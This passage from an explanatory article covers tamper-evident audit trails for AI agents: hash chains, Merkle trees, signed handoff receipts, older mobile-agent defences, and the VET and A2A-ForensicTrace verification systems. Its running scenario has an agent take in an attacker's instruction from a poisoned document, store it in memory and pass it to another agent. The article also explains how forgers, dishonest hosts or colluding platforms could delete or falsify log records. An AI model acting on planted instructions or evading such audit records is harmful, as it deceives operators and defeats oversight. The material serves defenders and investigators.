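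Deleting records from the end of the chain is easier. If the forger deletes record 4, the other three records still match their hashes, and the chain contains no sign that P's state ever went to C. To make such a deletion detectable, A has to store a copy of its latest hash with someone else, such as B or a public log that only accepts additions. A has to do this often, because a forger can still delete any records made since the last stored hash without being noticed. If A stores a hash once an hour, a forger can remove up to an hour of records.

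To check only one record in a simple chain, C would need every later record up to the lodged hash, including some that A might want to keep private. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, covers every record. To show that one record belongs to the tree, A supplies only the neighbouring hash at each level. For 10,000 records, that means 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes.

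*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that restricts what agents do on a person's own computer and records their actions in such a tree. Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete, checkable record of these actions. PunkGo's median delay was under 1.3 milliseconds per action, at about 400 actions a second. But someone with administrator rights can still halt the program and rebuild the whole tree with different records. A's operator has these rights on A, so C would still need a root that A had stored elsewhere earlier.

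### Signatures and handoff receipts

A signs a lodged hash with a private key, so anyone with the matching public key can check that the hash came from A. P must not have access to the private key, or P could sign false records in A's name.

A signature from A alone can't prove that C received anything. When P's state goes from A to C, both platforms should therefore sign for it:

1. A adds a record of the copy to its chain. It then sends C the files with a signed offer that contains their digests and A's latest hash.
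2. If the files match the digests, C adds the offer to its own chain and signs an acceptance that contains C's latest hash.
3. A adds C's acceptance to its chain, and both platforms keep the two signed messages as a receipt.

In the toy example, A's offer contains the hash 355. Once C has it, A can't change or delete any of the four records without contradicting its own signature. The receipt also shows the order of events without relying on the platforms' clocks. Since 355 covers record 1, A must have recorded P's reading of the document before C accepted the copy. The receipt should state that P was copied, not moved, so that C knows another P may still be running on A.

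On day 9, the receipt would tell C where its P came from, though not whether P was clean when it arrived.

C could also accept the state and never sign for it. A would then have an unanswered offer but no proof that C received P. A could reduce this risk by encrypting the state and releasing the key only after C had signed for the package. An operator who copies P's directory by hand bypasses the procedure, so C should refuse to start any imported agent that has no receipt.

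P's handoff to Q needs the same kind of receipt, with an identifier for the task. Otsuka and colleagues list two-sided signing of delegated tasks as a research direction, because existing proposals aren't ready for production. They also found no widely adopted standard for matching the logs of different organisations, so A, B and C would have to agree on their own format.

### An older version of the problem

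In the 1990s, researchers studied mobile agents, programs that moved from host to host carrying their running state, for example to collect offers from several shops. A dishonest shop could change the agent's code or the offers it had already collected. *Security of mobile agents*, by Zwierko and Kotulski, surveys the defences against such tampering.

Giovanni Vigna proposed cryptographic traces in 1998. Each host logs the statements the agent executes there and submits a hash of the log when the agent has finished. The host also signs the steps that depend on outside information, such as a price from its database. If a result later looks suspicious, the agent's owner requests the logs, checks them against the hashes and uses them to verify the execution. If a host had changed the agent's code or state, its log would be one that the program could not have produced. Zwierko and Kotulski note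 that hosts must keep many large logs, and that nobody checks them until something looks wrong.

Fritz Hohl's reference states allowed earlier checks. A reference state is the state an agent would have if an honest host had run it. The next host on the route repeats the previous host's work from the recorded inputs and compares the result with the state that arrived. If two neighbouring hosts collude, the second can approve the first one's false result.

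Other designs protected the agent's route as well as its results. In one that Zwierko and Kotulski describe, the chain has the form

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ, mₙ, idₙ₊₁)

where mₙ is the result from host n, rₙ is a secret random number and idₙ₊₁ names the next host. Each host also encrypts these three items for the agent's owner, who can later check both the results and the route.

Zwierko and Kotulski say this design prevents any host from altering earlier results, but colluding hosts can still delete some. Suppose an agent visits hosts 1 to 5, and hosts 2 and 5 collude. Host 2 writes a new entry that names host 5 as the next stop, and host 5 discards the entries from hosts 3 and 4. The shortened chain is consistent. With two-sided receipts, host 3 would still have host 2's signature on the original handoff, but someone would have to think to ask host 3 for it.

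### Why replay no longer works so simply

Much of this carries over to language-model agents. A can submit a hash now and provide the full log only if someone needs it, and it can name the next platform in every handoff record. But the main threat is different. Vigna and Hohl wanted to catch hosts that ran an honest program incorrectly. Here, A may have run P correctly, but P still stored the attacker's instruction because it read a poisoned document. If C repeated P's work with the same document, P might well store the instruction again, and the check would pass.

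Replay also works only if identical inputs give identical results, which isn't always true of a language model. Suppose a model repeats its original choice 95% of the time at each step. Over 50 independent steps, an untampered run would match its replay only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰), so a mismatch would be very weak evidence of tampering.

A platform can avoid part of this problem by treating each of the model's replies as outside information, like the shop's price in Vigna's scheme. The checker takes the recorded replies as given and reruns only the harness, which is ordinary software. This can show whether the harness carried out the tool call in the model's reply, but the checker then needs evidence that the replies are genuine.

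### Two systems that outsiders can check

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) provides such evidence for agents whose model runs on an outside company's service. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) instead preserves records of exchanges between agents that use Agent2Agent (A2A), a common protocol for finding other agents and giving them tasks.

| | VET | A2A-ForensicTrace |
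|---|---|---|
| What a successful check shows | An output came from the declared services through the declared steps | Nobody has changed the saved records since someone signed them |
| Whom the checker has to trust | The notary, the model's provider and the other services the agent uses | Whoever runs the recording, signing and checking software and lists the trusted keys |
| What the tests measured | Added delay | Results in 240 staged runs, and checking time |
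| What can still go wrong | The host hides outputs or presents an old proof as new | Records were missing or false before signing |

In VET, a public document specifies the agent's model, the services it uses, and the exact rules for building requests and reading replies. A notary helps the host prove that each model reply is genuine. The host and the notary each hold part of what is needed for the encrypted connection to the provider, so neither can complete it alone. Without the notary, the host would hold all the keys on its side of the connection and could invent a conversation afterwards. Only the host can read the conversation, but the notary signs a commitment to it. The host can then show a checker the relevant parts while hiding passwords or private prompts.

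If A used VET, it could not invent a reply from P's model or secretly substitute a cheaper model, as long as the notary and the provider were honest. A could still run P several times and show C only the most convenient result. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this and say that VET doesn't yet prevent a host from reusing old proofs.

The paper describes the delay as typically less than three times that of a direct call. This is true of the first message, which took 16–77% longer than a direct call across five models. By the 32nd message, four of the five had passed that limit, taking 3.4 to 7.9 times as long as a direct call. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, a direct call took 1.8 seconds, the first message took 2.5 seconds, and the 32nd took 6.6 seconds. The later ratios may be somewhat too high, because the baseline is a single short direct call, and direct calls may also slow down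 as a conversation grows.

The requests in these tests were small. Each contained 500 bytes plus the earlier conversation, so the 32nd would be about 47 kilobytes. The team's own notaries could handle only 64 kilobytes, which an agent that loads long memory files could exceed in its first message. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older parts of a conversation to save time, but the research on poisoned memory showed that an agent's summaries can lose the source of a statement.

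For public information such as market prices, a faster method sends requests through a program in protected hardware. This added at most 18% to the delay, but the program can read everything that passes through it. A trading agent that used this method for prices and the notary for the model took 5.8 seconds per decision. With protected hardware for both, it took 4.2 seconds.

A2A-ForensicTrace splits an exchange between agents into separate records, such as the request, the response and the files returned, and adds links between them. It builds a Merkle tree over the records and links, then signs the root together with a digest of the whole collection. An investigator can check this later without access to either platform. If the records are intact, the software checks for six suspicious patterns, including an agent using a capability it hadn't declared or fetching a forbidden web address.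 If something necessary is missing, it reports that the evidence is inconclusive, which is safer than counting the exchange as clean. It isn't designed to prove where a model's reply came from.

In the tests, the software found the expected pattern in all 120 staged cases and raised no alarm in 120 harmless ones. But the small model that chose the agents' actions made the same choice in all 20 runs of each case, so the 240 runs are closer to 12 situations repeated 20 times than to 240 separate tests. Everything ran on one laptop, and the same team wrote both the situations and the rules. Alshammari and colleagues also didn't systematically alter signed records to test whether the software would detect the changes, so the evidence that it can detect tampering is mainly the known strength of its hash function and signatures.

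Checking a collection of 1,000 records and links took a median of 31 milliseconds. None of the six patterns covers an instruction that an agent has stored in its memory and passes on in an ordinary task. The software would probably find nothing wrong with P's message to Q, although the preserved message would help responders who already suspected P. The software would not record that an operator copied P's state to C, because the operator did so without using A2A.

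VET authenticates what the model replied and A2A-ForensicTrace preserves what the agents exchanged, so the two could complement each other. Nobody has tested them together, and the combination would still leave out most of what happens to an agent's memory.

### Where a checkable record falls short

A deceived agent can have a flawless record. Otsuka and colleagues point out that protected hardware will run a hijacked agent as reliably as any other, and that an audit trail will record its actions just as accurately. P's signatures would all be valid on day 9. The record can still help responders by showing that P copied a line from an outside document, which is much more useful to them than certifying P's good behaviour. Someone still has to recognise that the line is malicious.

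A dishonest host can also sign false entries. Receipts limit this for exchanges between platforms. If A claims that it sent Q a harmless task, B can produce A's signature on a different one. But A can still lie about which documents P read, because nobody else saw it. Sardianos and colleagues accept that one operator's records can't prevent such lies, and that the best available defense is to make them conflict with records kept by others. If A and B collude, only a third party's records can expose the lie.

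Many platforms won't take part. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 24.4% of organisations said they had full visibility of communication between their agents. If a task went from A to B through a platform that keeps no history, A could still sign a record of what it sent, and B could sign a record of what it received. Responders would then know where the gap was and could treat everything that came out of it as untrusted.

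C could instead refuse every agent without a history, but this would exclude honest operators who can't afford to keep one. Otsuka and colleagues also warn that strict identity rules can push employees to run their agents through unapproved channels that nobody logs. Limiting agents without a history to low-risk work, as in the defence against tainted state, would be more practical.

Full logs also contain private conversations, trade secrets and sometimes passwords. A can keep the contents to itself, publish only the Merkle roots and show C individual records when there is a reason to. Each record should include a secret random number, as in the mobile-agent chain. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short entry, such as a price, by hashing every likely value. Keeping the contents separate from the hashes also lets A delete someone's personal data without breaking the chain.

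Otsuka and colleagues observe that the timing of checks and the parties involved can still reveal what an organisation's agents are doing. Investigators need to connect events across agents and platforms, but privacy requires that outsiders can't, and no current system fully achieves both. Pustozerova and colleagues add that someone might attack a company just to make it disclose secrets in its incident report, so a report should contain much less than the log.

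Hashes take little storage. If each of the sixty agents makes 500 model calls a day with 200 kilobytes of input each, one 32-byte hash per call would take less than a megabyte a day, while storing every input would take 6 gigabytes a day, or about 1.1 terabytes in six months. Operators could save much of that space by storing repeated text only once. Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether a busy system could handle the overhead of recording at all five of their points.

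### How long to keep it

The EU's AI Act will require providers and users of high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify what to record about tool calls, memory writes or delegated tasks. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Zhang's paper, from February 2026, gives the earlier date of 2 August 2026.

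An agent that decides welfare claims would probably count as high-risk, but an ordinary purchasing agent like P probably wouldn't, so its operator might never have to meet this minimum. The Act's separate duty to report serious incidents depends on harm, so it wouldn't cover a planted instruction that had not yet caused any, even in a high-risk agent.

Keeping logs for six months may not be enough to trace a slow compromise. If an agent stores an instruction on 1 January and first acts on it on 1 September, an operator that keeps logs for six months will have deleted everything from before 1 March. Responders could see what the agent did in September but not where the instruction came from.

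The model's provider may keep even less. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing.

Sardianos and colleagues recommend keeping hashes for years, even if the contents must be deleted sooner. An old hash can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but it can't restore a deleted one. For an agent's memory, it would be better for A to keep the source of each entry for as long as P still has that entry or anything derived from it. The record of the poisoned document would then still exist when the instruction took effect, however long that took.
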